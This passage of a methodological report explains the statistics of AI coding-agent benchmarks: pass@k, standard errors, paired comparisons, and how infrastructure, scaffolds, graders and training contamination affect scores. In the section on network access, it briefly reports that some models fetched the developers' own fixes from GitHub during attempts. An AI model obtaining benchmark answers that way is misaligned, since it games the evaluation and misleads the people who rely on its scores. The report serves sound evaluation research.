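DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5). If it had the same 34.4% chance on every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because some tasks were easy for the agent and others were nearly impossible. Devstral-2, a stronger model, was more consistent. In nano-agent, it solved 63.5% of the tasks on an average attempt, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of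 49.1%.

Pass@1 is the right measure for someone who will give an agent one try and use the result. Pass@k is useful when something can reliably pick out the successful attempt, as a proof checker can in mathematics. But a programmer who gets five patches and has no hidden tests has to work out which one is right. Pass@k also suits some assessments of danger, since a hacker may need to break in only once. For a job that an agent repeats without supervision, such as processing invoices every night, pass^k is more informative.

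Pass@k also gives a faulty grader more chances to accept an incorrect answer. If tests accept 15% of incorrect patches, and these mistakes are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one of five incorrect patches passes. The real figure is probably lower, because an agent often repeats the same mistake, but the tests still need to be especially good for a high pass@k to be trusted.

Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound and pass^k a pessimistic one. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, so one agent's pass@5 can't be compared with another's pass@3. The choice of measure can affect a score more than the choice of model. According to Pigott, counting only the best of five runs on each task would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score on ExpertCrowd-SWE from 67.3% to 80.9%, which is one reason developers need to disclose when they report the best of several runs.

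### The standard error of a score

To account for luck in the choice of tasks, Miller treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. The standard error is then roughly the typical gap between the benchmark score and the score on the whole pool.

For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the formula takes only a few steps. Let *p* be the agent's true success rate on the pool. A pass counts as 1, which is 1 − *p* above the true rate, and happens with probability *p*. A failure counts as 0, which is *p* below the true rate, and happens with probability 1 − *p*. The average squared distance from the true rate, called the variance, is:

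*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

Averaging over *n* independent tasks divides the variance by *n*. The standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Evaluators don't know *p*, so they use the observed score instead. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. For 50% on 66 tasks, it is 6.2 points.

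A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If someone repeated the evaluation many times with fresh tasks from the pool, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The interval is 76.5% to 83.5% for the larger benchmark and 38% to 62% for the smaller one. For the agent that solved 21 of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, the interval is about 42% to 74%, so reporting its score as 58.33% overstates the precision.

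With one attempt per task, the formula already covers both kinds of luck, because the variance of the results includes both. An agent may pass because the task was easy for it or because the attempt went well.

The formula is unreliable when there are few tasks and the score is close to 0% or 100%. For an agent that solves ten tasks out of ten, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent could never fail. The Wilson interval (1927) gives a more sensible range of 72% to 100%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers a free program that calculates this interval and most of the other statistics in this area from a table of results.

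A standard error accounts only for chance, not for an unrepresentative choice of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, it applies at best to a hypothetical pool of tasks chosen in the same way.

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Most people who read a benchmark score want to know how the model will do on their own tasks, and for them the formula above gives the right interval. That interval is too wide if the question is only how well an agent does on these 500 tasks, because then only the attempts can vary. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this case to a driving theory test whose questions are all published, where it doesn't matter how a learner would do on other questions.

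### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 77% on the same 500 tasks. Their standard errors are 1.79 and 1.88 points. If the two models had attempted separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(1.79² + 1.88²) = 2.6 points

The 95% interval for A's lead would then run from −2.1 to 8.1 points. Since this range includes zero, B could well be as good as A or better.

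That calculation allows for the possibility that A got easier tasks, which can't have happened, because both models had the same ones. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which looks at the difference on each task. A task that both models pass, or both fail, contributes a difference of zero. Only the tasks on which they disagree affect the result:

paired standard error = √((share of tasks on which they disagree − gap²) / *n*)

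Suppose A and B disagree on 51 of the 500 tasks, about 10%, with A alone passing 33 and B alone passing 18. The gap is still 15 tasks, or 3 points, but the standard error is now √((0.102 − 0.03²) / 500), or 1.4 points. The interval runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points, so it now narrowly excludes zero.

Calculating the smaller error takes no extra testing, but it requires each model's result on each task. Someone with only the two overall scores can't tell whether the models disagreed on 15 tasks or 200. This is a good reason to publish results task by task.

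The example is somewhat favourable, because most pairs of models disagree more often. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually about as large as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. At 80% on 500 tasks, that is 1.8 points, which is what we would expect if the two models disagreed on about 16% of the tasks. A lead of 3 points would then have an interval of −0.5 to 6.5, which includes zero. For a typical pair of models at that level, the lead would have to be at least 3.5 points to be distinguishable from zero.

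### Tasks that resemble each other

The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent. But nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, and an agent that knows how Django is organised will probably do better on many of those tasks. Related tasks give less information than the same number of unrelated ones, just as a pollster learns less from ten people in one family than from ten strangers.

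Miller adjusts for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The evaluator sorts the tasks into groups, or clusters, and adds a term to the squared standard error:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/*n*²) × sum of (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different tasks in the same cluster, *s̄* is the average score on the benchmark, and the sum counts every such pair in both orders. A product is positive when both scores are above the average or both are below it. If the scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the positive products outweigh the negative ones and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

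For example, a benchmark might have 500 tasks, ten from each of 50 projects, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a project. For clusters of equal size, the adjustment multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (cluster size − 1) × correlation), which here is √1.9, or 1.38. Even this low correlation raises the standard error of an 80% score from 1.8 points to 2.5.

Miller found larger effects in real data. DROP, a reading comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one (1.34 against 0.44). On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each asked in ten languages, the clustered standard error was almost twice the ordinary one.

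Adjusting the standard error for clustering works well only when there are many clusters. SWE-bench Verified has only 12, one for each project, and some are tiny, so even the adjusted standard error would be unreliable. A user with a different kind of project should treat the score as closer to evidence from a dozen cases than from 500.

### More attempts or more tasks?

Repeated attempts at one task also form a cluster. If an agent attempts each of 500 tasks five times, Miller's solution is to average the five attempts at each task and then calculate the standard error from the 500 averages. At a score of 80%, putting all 2,500 results into the ordinary formula would give a standard error of 0.8 points, which is too small for predicting results on new tasks.

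The result depends on how much of the variance comes from each source. For *K* attempts at each of *n* tasks:

standard error = √((variance between tasks + variance between attempts / *K*) / *n*)

More attempts reduce only the second part. More tasks reduce both.

Miller considers a case where the success rates on different tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The variance between tasks is then 1/12 and the variance between attempts is 1/6. On 500 tasks, one attempt per task gives a standard error of 2.2 points, four attempts give 1.6, and even an unlimited number would leave 1.3. Running 1,500 tasks once each would also give 1.3 points.

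Figures from Bjarnason and colleagues let us estimate how much of the chance in a real agent's score comes from the choice of tasks and how much from variation between runs. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym scored 34.4%, so the standard error of a single run is 2.1 points. Its scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Since variances add, the choice of tasks must account for √(2.1² − 1.5²), or about 1.5 points as well. Averaging all ten runs would reduce the total standard error only from 2.1 to 1.6 points.

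Repeated runs help even less on other benchmarks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou and Wen, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 short programming problems and found that no amount of repetition could narrow the confidence interval by more than 23% for any model, or by more than 14% for the median model. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, where Pigott ran every model five times, the intervals are ±3.3 to ±5.5 points when they allow for the choice of tasks, and ±0.4 to ±1.9 when they cover only variation between runs.

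Wang finds that in paired comparisons, where two models attempt the same tasks, noise from attempts is usually larger than noise from tasks, and that averaging attempts helps a lot. This differs from the conclusion above because models with similar scores tend to do badly on the same tasks, so subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels most of the variation between tasks. It doesn't cancel the luck in their attempts, which is independent for each model.

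Pairing can help a lot when two models are closely related. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model that had started from the same point in training. An unpaired comparison didn't distinguish them. In a paired comparison, the better version led by 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. When he also averaged results over five successive stages of training, the lead rose to 3.5 standard errors. For HumanEval, which has 164 problems, he estimates that two typical models scoring near 50% must be 11 points apart for an unpaired comparison to distinguish them. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

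Running an agent repeatedly on the same tasks is a good way to find out whether a change has improved it, but doesn't tell us much about how good the agent is overall. Even in a comparison, the variation between tasks never cancels completely, so at some point only adding more tasks will make the result more precise.

### Error bars that are too small

Many published scores have no margin of error, and many others have one that covers only part of the uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that SWE-bench reports no margin, while PaperBench and OpenAI's system cards count only the variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks. OpenAI warns that its method can make these margins too narrow.

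In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and update web applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored within 0.001 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model's score varied by about 0.025 between runs, so nobody should rank one above the other. Even a gap of 0.1, about four times that variation, wouldn't have justified a ranking on its own, because the benchmark has only 32 applications and another 32 might have favoured the other model.

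Terminal-Bench 2.0 has the same problem on a larger scale. The intervals on its leaderboard reflect only the variation between reruns of its 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and differences between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The leaderboard therefore provides little evidence about which of two neighbouring models is better, although they may not be equally good.

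When a model judge does the grading, the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions add further uncertainty. Messing studied a safety benchmark in which three model judges assessed 141 chatbot responses. The choice of judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular responses for another 16.7%. In this case and a second one, about political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included these sources, so a reported error of 1 point should have been between 2.1 and 3.3 points.

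A larger benchmark doesn't correct a judge's bias, because a judge that is too strict on the first hundred responses will be too strict on the next thousand. More data can even make the result more misleading, by narrowing the confidence interval around the wrong number. Messing tested this with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. He took the average verdict of three judges with five different prompts as the true value. With 2,000 comparisons, the 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and prompt contained that value only 78% of the time.

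Using several judges helps more than running one judge repeatedly. On the safety benchmark, Messing estimates that three judges with three prompts each would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost of a single verdict per response. Adding repeated verdicts and two more prompts would cost 120 times as much as the single verdict and reduce the error by only another 5%.

These percentages don't apply to benchmarks such as SWE-bench, where rerunning the tests on the same patch gives the same result, apart from the occasional unstable test. They also measure only how consistent the judges are, not how accurate they are.

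Readers of a leaderboard also make many comparisons at once. Nine models form 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, a test with a 5% error rate would still find a difference in about two of the pairs on average. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. Chandrahas applied such a correction to nine models from 2024 or earlier on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, would have been statistically significant on an ordinary test but were not after the correction. He had only the overall scores, so he couldn't make paired comparisons, which might have separated some of these models.

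### Choosing the number of tasks in advance

Evaluators can work out beforehand how many tasks they need. They have to decide on the smallest gap they want to detect, how often they are willing to see a gap that isn't there (usually 5%), and how often they want to find a real gap of that size (usually 80%). Miller gives a general formula. For two models that attempt each task once, it becomes:

*n* = 7.85 × (share of tasks on which they disagree − gap²) / gap²

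The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. The share of disagreements has to come from earlier results or a small trial. The formula gives these approximate numbers of tasks:

| Share of tasks on which the models disagree | To detect a gap of 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,950 | 860 | 310 |
| 16% | 3,130 | 1,390 | 490 |
| 25% | 4,900 | 2,170 | 780 |

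The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified are thus about enough to detect a 5-point gap between two typical models that score around 80%. In the earlier example, 500 tasks were also enough to detect a 3-point gap between models that disagreed on 10% of tasks. But if the true gap between such models is 3 points, an evaluation of that size will detect it only a little more than half the time.

Evaluators who can't add tasks can instead calculate the smallest gap they are likely to detect, which is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. For Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, at a score of 80% and with Wang's rule of thumb, this is 12 points. Running such a benchmark once to choose between two models that are probably 3 points apart is close to a waste of money.

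More attempts per question can help when comparing two agents. In Miller's example of a benchmark with 198 questions, making ten attempts per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from about 13 points to under 8. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Their calculation covers only chance variation between attempts, so those runs can show which agent is better on the benchmark's 500 tasks, but the other agent could still be better on a different 500.

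The best balance between tasks and attempts also depends on what they cost. Writing and checking a new task can take an expert days, while another attempt may cost a few dollars. Zhou and Wen derive a formula for the number of attempts per task that gives the most precise score for a given budget:

attempts per task = √((variance between attempts / variance between tasks) × (cost of a new task / cost of an attempt))

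For the median model in their study, the ratio of the variances was 0.34. With that ratio, if a new task cost 100 times as much as an attempt, about six attempts per task would be best, though a few more or fewer would make little difference to the precision. Whatever the costs, they recommend at least two or three attempts per task, because with only one, nobody can tell how much of the variation comes from the attempts and how much from the tasks.

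## How much do the computer and the software around the model change the score?

The standard errors in the last section assume that every run uses the same settings. When two companies test their own models, the settings usually differ, and this can change the scores by more than the gap between the models. An agent's score measures the whole system, which includes the model, the scaffold, the machine's memory and processor, the time limit, the network connection, the installed packages and the number of tokens the agent may use. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and many practitioners' records, and concluded that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system.

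### Memory and processor

The best measurement of the computer's effect on the score is Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends how much memory and processor power to give each task. Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and its engineers noticed that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because containers crashed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model.

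A container has two resource settings, a guaranteed amount and a limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so a brief spike in memory could end an attempt. The official leaderboard ran on a service that tolerated short overruns.

The engineers then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. From the strictest setting to the unlimited one, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 percentage points.

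The gain had two causes, fewer crashes and easier tasks. Between the strict setting and three times the recommended amounts, errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than chance could explain. Most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Between three times the recommended amounts and no limit, errors fell by only 1.6 points more, while the score rose by almost 4 points. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than half of that rise must have come from attempts that hadn't been crashing. The extra resources made the tasks easier because agents could now install large packages and run test suites that need a lot of memory.

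One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models first install a standard set of data science packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent starts writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which needs far less memory. Tight limits therefore favour agents that use few resources, while generous limits favour agents that use whatever is available. Both are reasonable to test, but scores obtained under different limits aren't comparable.

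Anthropic recommends that benchmark makers specify both a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher limit, set so that scores at the two differ by no more than chance would explain. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guaranteed amount met this condition, but other benchmarks will need their own figure. On 227 SWE-bench tasks, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, because those tasks need less of it.

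Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead of less than 3 points unless the settings are documented and matched. That threshold is low, because with only 89 tasks, much larger leads could be due to luck even on identical machines.

### Time, network and packages

A time limit partly tests how fast the model's servers respond. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the servers, but they didn't measure the effect. The effect may often be small, since an agent that runs out of time is often failing already. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), nine of 45 attempts by the open model Qwen3.8-27B ran out of time under a 96-minute limit. With a ten-hour limit, none did, but the number of solved tasks changed by only one.

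Network access has a much larger effect. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the developers' own fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked the agents' network access to everything except the model.

Cutting off the network during grading can cause false rejections, because some programs download packages when they are built. A common remedy is to store the packages that the reference solution needs. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, tried this on 11 selected SWE-bench Pro tasks in the programming language Go. The reference solution passed on every task, but 6 of 15 patches that the benchmark had previously accepted failed. On one task, patches from three models failed because each used a version of a package that wasn't in the store. All six passed again once the researchers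 supplied the packages those patches required.

Ding and colleagues had picked tasks where this problem was likely, so the result doesn't show how common it is. In a broader sample, they switched the network off. This could have affected 59 accepted patches, and none of them failed. With only 59 patches, the true failure rate could still be almost 5%.

### Changing the scaffold

A bad connection between the scaffold and the benchmark can greatly lower the score. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with the model GLM 5.1 on 350 tasks. When the model had to write its patch as text, 69.1% of the patches were too badly formatted to apply, and the agent solved 19.3% of the tasks. When the model edited the files and the evaluation software generated the patch from those edits, the agent solved 71.2%.

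With the connection fixed, each of seven scaffolds ran three times with each of three models, under the same time limit and without internet access. The best scaffold beat the worst by 10 points with GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and by 24 points with Qwen 3.6-flash. Hermes Agent came first with all three models.

In other studies, the best scaffold depends on the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) covers 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a scaffold built for programming beat a general one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On web browsing tasks, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

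Liu and Han repeated each model's run with nothing changed, which most such studies don't do. They tested seven models in three scaffolds that programmers use: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks they used from SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, as did running the same agent again, while changing the model changed 26%. On 445 easier tasks, they could rule out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of their twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

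OpenCode was an exception in both directions. It scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks, but 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard ones. Someone who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about OpenCode.

The size of the effect varies widely between studies. Some of the largest gaps come from small models or from scaffolds that do very little. Others may be mostly due to chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold changed GPT-4o's result by four tasks out of 15, but rerunning a Claude model with the same setup changed its result by two.

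The evidence is mixed on whether the scaffold matters less as models improve. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) predicted that it would, and tested five models on questions for general-purpose assistants. But on the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points, and that model gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's weaker models did. On Liu and Han's easier tasks, however, Claude Opus 5.5's scores in all three scaffolds were within about 2 points of each other. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), in which agents handle 20 successive requests on one project, found that with each of four models, mini-SWE-agent did at least as well as every richer scaffold tested, and up to 29 points better.

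### The token budget

Scaffolds differ even more in how many tokens they use. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, cite Terminal-Bench results in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another, with the lower-scoring scaffold using 65 times as many input tokens. In their own tests of two models on 50 tasks, the number of tokens used per solved task varied about 40-fold between scaffolds, but no scaffold scored more than 8 points above another.

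Much of an agent's token use is repetition, because the scaffold normally resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, including an opening text that describes the tools. Liu and Han measured this opening at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Over 50 steps, the opening alone adds up to 830,000 tokens in Claude Code and 40,000 in mini-SWE-agent. A limit on total tokens would therefore hurt Claude Code much more than a limit on steps would. Either limit favors some scaffolds over others, so evaluators have to say which one they used.

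A limit on the length of a single response can matter too, and probably explains OpenCode's poor result with Qwen3.8-27B. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 failed. When Liu and Han reran the affected tasks with a higher limit, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This rise fits the explanation but was not statistically significant.

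A bigger token budget doesn't always raise the score. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may make better use of the extra tokens.

### One scaffold for all, or the best for each?

Evaluators disagree about whether to use one plain scaffold for every model, as CAIS does, or the best scaffold for each. Epoch AI's Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists each model only with the scaffold that gave it the highest score.

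Testing models in the same scaffold removes one possible explanation for a difference in their scores. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of their nine benchmarks already had results for at least four of their models in the same scaffold. Listing each model with its best scaffold also favors models that people submit more often. If ten submissions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

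The case against is that a common scaffold can suit one model and cripple another. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, ran three small open models in six scaffolds on the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. These are the numbers of tasks solved in the four scaffolds that let the model direct its own work:

| Scaffold | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
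| OpenHands | 63 | 42 | 54 |
| OpenCode | 61 | 51 | 44 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 57 | 49 | 22 |
| SWE-agent | 22 | 51 | 31 |

Even when two models are tested in the same scaffold, which one scores higher can depend on the scaffold. In SWE-agent, GLM-4.7-Flash scores more than twice as high as Qwen3-Coder-Next, but in OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next leads by 21 tasks.

Developers may also train a model to work with their own scaffold. In *AgencyBench* (2026), proprietary models did best in their makers' software, but the test covered only ten scenarios and GPT-5.2 gained 1.3%. Liu and Han found little sign of such an advantage for Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. The advantage was about 2 points on the easier tasks, which was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, and there was none on the hard tasks.

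A model may not have a single underlying ability that a common scaffold could reveal. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined how agents found results when reproducing scientific papers. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from the printed output of unmodified code and 3% from looking at a figure. In a scaffold called CORE-Agent, the same model's shares were 21% and 31%.

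Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, offer a way out of the dispute, which is to test every model in several scaffolds. They estimate how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *S*/*s* + *R*/(*t* × *s*))

*M* is the variance due to lasting differences between models. *T* is the variance that arises because different models do well on different tasks, and *S* is the variance that arises because different models do well with different scaffolds. *R* is the remaining variance. The benchmark has *t* tasks and uses *s* scaffolds.

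Suppose *M* and *S* are both 1, *T* is 2 and *R* is 3. With 100 tasks in one scaffold, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.02 + 1 + 0.03), or 0.49. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.50. But if the evaluators use the same 100 attempts to run 25 tasks in each of four scaffolds, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.08 + 0.25 + 0.03), or 0.74.

Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard rank models and scaffolds. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models alone. Adding more tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of ranking models alone by at most 0.10. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds.

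For someone who will use a particular product, the right score is the one for that product's combination of model and scaffold, and the dispute hardly matters. A claim that one model is better than another needs results from several scaffolds. If the models' ranking changes between scaffolds, evaluators should report the change and not just an average.

### Running again and grading again

Evaluators can repeat an evaluation in two ways. They can run the agent again, which produces new work and may change the result for any of the reasons above, or they can regrade the agent's saved work. Regrading is much cheaper, but it tests the grader and its environment and doesn't measure how consistent the agent is.

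Regrading saved conversations can reveal serious grading faults. On TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents change flight bookings for a simulated customer, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard showed a general-purpose scaffold 13 points behind one made for the benchmark. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that the grader ran only when a conversation ended in certain ways. It had graded 51% of the general scaffold's conversations, and the leaderboard had recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the rest, without rerunning any agent, the scaffold's score rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error. Hardy and colleagues' nine benchmarks include this one, so the same fault may have caused part of the scaffold effect they measured.

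A new version of a grader can also introduce errors. Liu regraded saved work from a later benchmark, τ²-bench, with newer versions of its software. One announced correction moved a model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In another case, the software misread four files, lowering their scores by 59 to 82 points, and nothing marked the new scores as wrong.

Ding and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of whether grading is repeatable. They used saved patches from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites its own agent and tests the new versions on SWE-bench Verified. There were 1,929 patches, each written by one version of the agent for one task. The researchers ran the tests on each patch six times, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. The choice of the best version and the ranking of the system's three variants stayed the same.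 Only two patches got different verdicts across the four-processor runs, and the same two were the only ones affected by the shortage of processor time.

The new verdicts differed from the saved ones for 23 patches. Seven differed because someone had since revised the list of required tests, and nine because the tests needed a web page that the isolated containers couldn't reach. The researchers couldn't explain the other seven, whose verdicts matched the saved ones on a second computer.

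They also tried rebuilt containers for the same tasks. The majority verdict of three runs changed for 16 patches (0.83%), and the best version and the ranking again stayed the same. Eight of these were Astropy patches that always failed in the old containers and always passed in the new ones. The old and new containers had different versions of pytest, but the researchers didn't establish that this caused the change.

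This is good evidence that stored containers can make the grading of finished patches very stable. It is weaker evidence that rankings will stay the same, because the gaps here were large. The best version solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to change to alter the choice. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 0.83% is about four tasks. If all four changed in one agent's favour, its score would rise by 0.8 points, which could easily reorder a close leaderboard.

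The patches also came from just three Python projects. Because they were already written, the experiment can't show whether the agents would have written equally good patches with less memory or in another scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine used scores to decide which versions to develop further, but Ding and colleagues tested only the final choices. A few different verdicts early on might have led it to different agents.

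### What others need to repeat a result

For someone else to repeat a score, the evaluators have to publish at least these settings:

- **Model:** the exact version, the company serving it, the reasoning setting and the temperature.
- **Scaffold:** its version, prompts and tools, how it shortens long conversations, and any code that connects it to the benchmark.
- **Limits:** the time, steps and tokens allowed, including the maximum length of one response, and how an attempt that reaches a limit is scored.
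- **Machine:** the processor, the guaranteed memory, the amount at which a container is killed, and how many attempts run at once.
- **Network:** what the agent can reach while it works, and what the tests can reach during grading.
- **Containers:** a permanent identifier for each one. A label such as "latest" isn't enough, because makers can replace what it points to, as they did in August 2026 for all 200 tasks in Ding and colleagues' study.
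- **Grader:** the version of its code and tests, and the share of attempts that it actually graded. After any regrading, Liu also asks for a list of the verdicts that changed.

Even with all of this, an exact repeat may be impossible. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change a model without renaming it or telling anyone, and companies eventually withdraw old models. Evaluators should therefore also publish the agents' patches and transcripts, so that others can at least repeat the grading.

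## Has the model seen the answers in training?

Even an evaluation that gives the same score every time can overrate a model that remembers some of the answers from training. This contamination is hard to avoid in programming because benchmark makers take many of their tasks from public code.

### How tasks get into training data

Developers train language models on text and code from the internet, and much of the code comes from GitHub. Each SWE-bench task is based on a GitHub pull request, so the issue, discussion, fix and tests were already online before the benchmark existed. Later versions of the project contain the corrected code, and release notes often describe the change. After the benchmark's release, more copies appear in datasets, leaderboard submissions and articles. Removing the benchmark's own files from the training data may therefore leave the original fix in place.

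A model's training cutoff is the date its developer stopped collecting training data. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) cite an earlier finding that 94% of SWE-bench's issues were older than the cutoffs of the most common models.

Writing tasks by hand doesn't fully prevent contamination. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public training collections, the Pile and the Stack, for code that matched benchmark solutions. They found perfect matches in the Pile for 12.2% of HumanEval problems, and in the Stack for 18.9%. For MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the figures were 3.6% and 20.8%.

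Some matches are not copies of the answer. One MBPP problem asks for the number of positive values in a list, and its solution matched an unrelated program's function for counting values of zero or less. The matching software compares the structure of programs and ignores names, so it treated the two as identical. A model trained on that function would have learned a common way to count things, which is the kind of skill training is meant to teach.

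### Recall, familiarity and skill

Training can help a model with a task in three ways. The model may recall the solution to that exact task. It may be familiar with the project and know, for example, where Django's login code is and what the functions are called. Or it may have general skill from reading thousands of programs with similar problems.

Only general skill carries over to a company's private code. A model's familiarity with Django is useful to people who work on Django, but a score that depends on it is a poor guide to how the model will do on projects it has never seen. Recalling old fixes has almost no practical use, because those bugs have already been fixed.

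Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tried to separate recall from familiarity. They gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. These are the average results for issues that didn't mention a file path or an import:

| Source of the issues | Models named a correct file |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 59% |
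| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 39% |
| Issues from other popular projects | 37% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember particular tasks and are also biased towards the twelve SWE-bench projects. Their figures support the first conclusion better than the second. Scores on newer issues from the twelve projects differed by only two points from scores on issues from other projects, such as NumPy and pandas. The gap should have been larger if familiarity with the twelve projects were important. Scores dropped much more between older and newer issues in the same projects, which suggests recall, although the right file may also have been harder to find for the newer issues. Finding the file is also only the first step in fixing a bug.

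### Asking a model to reproduce a task

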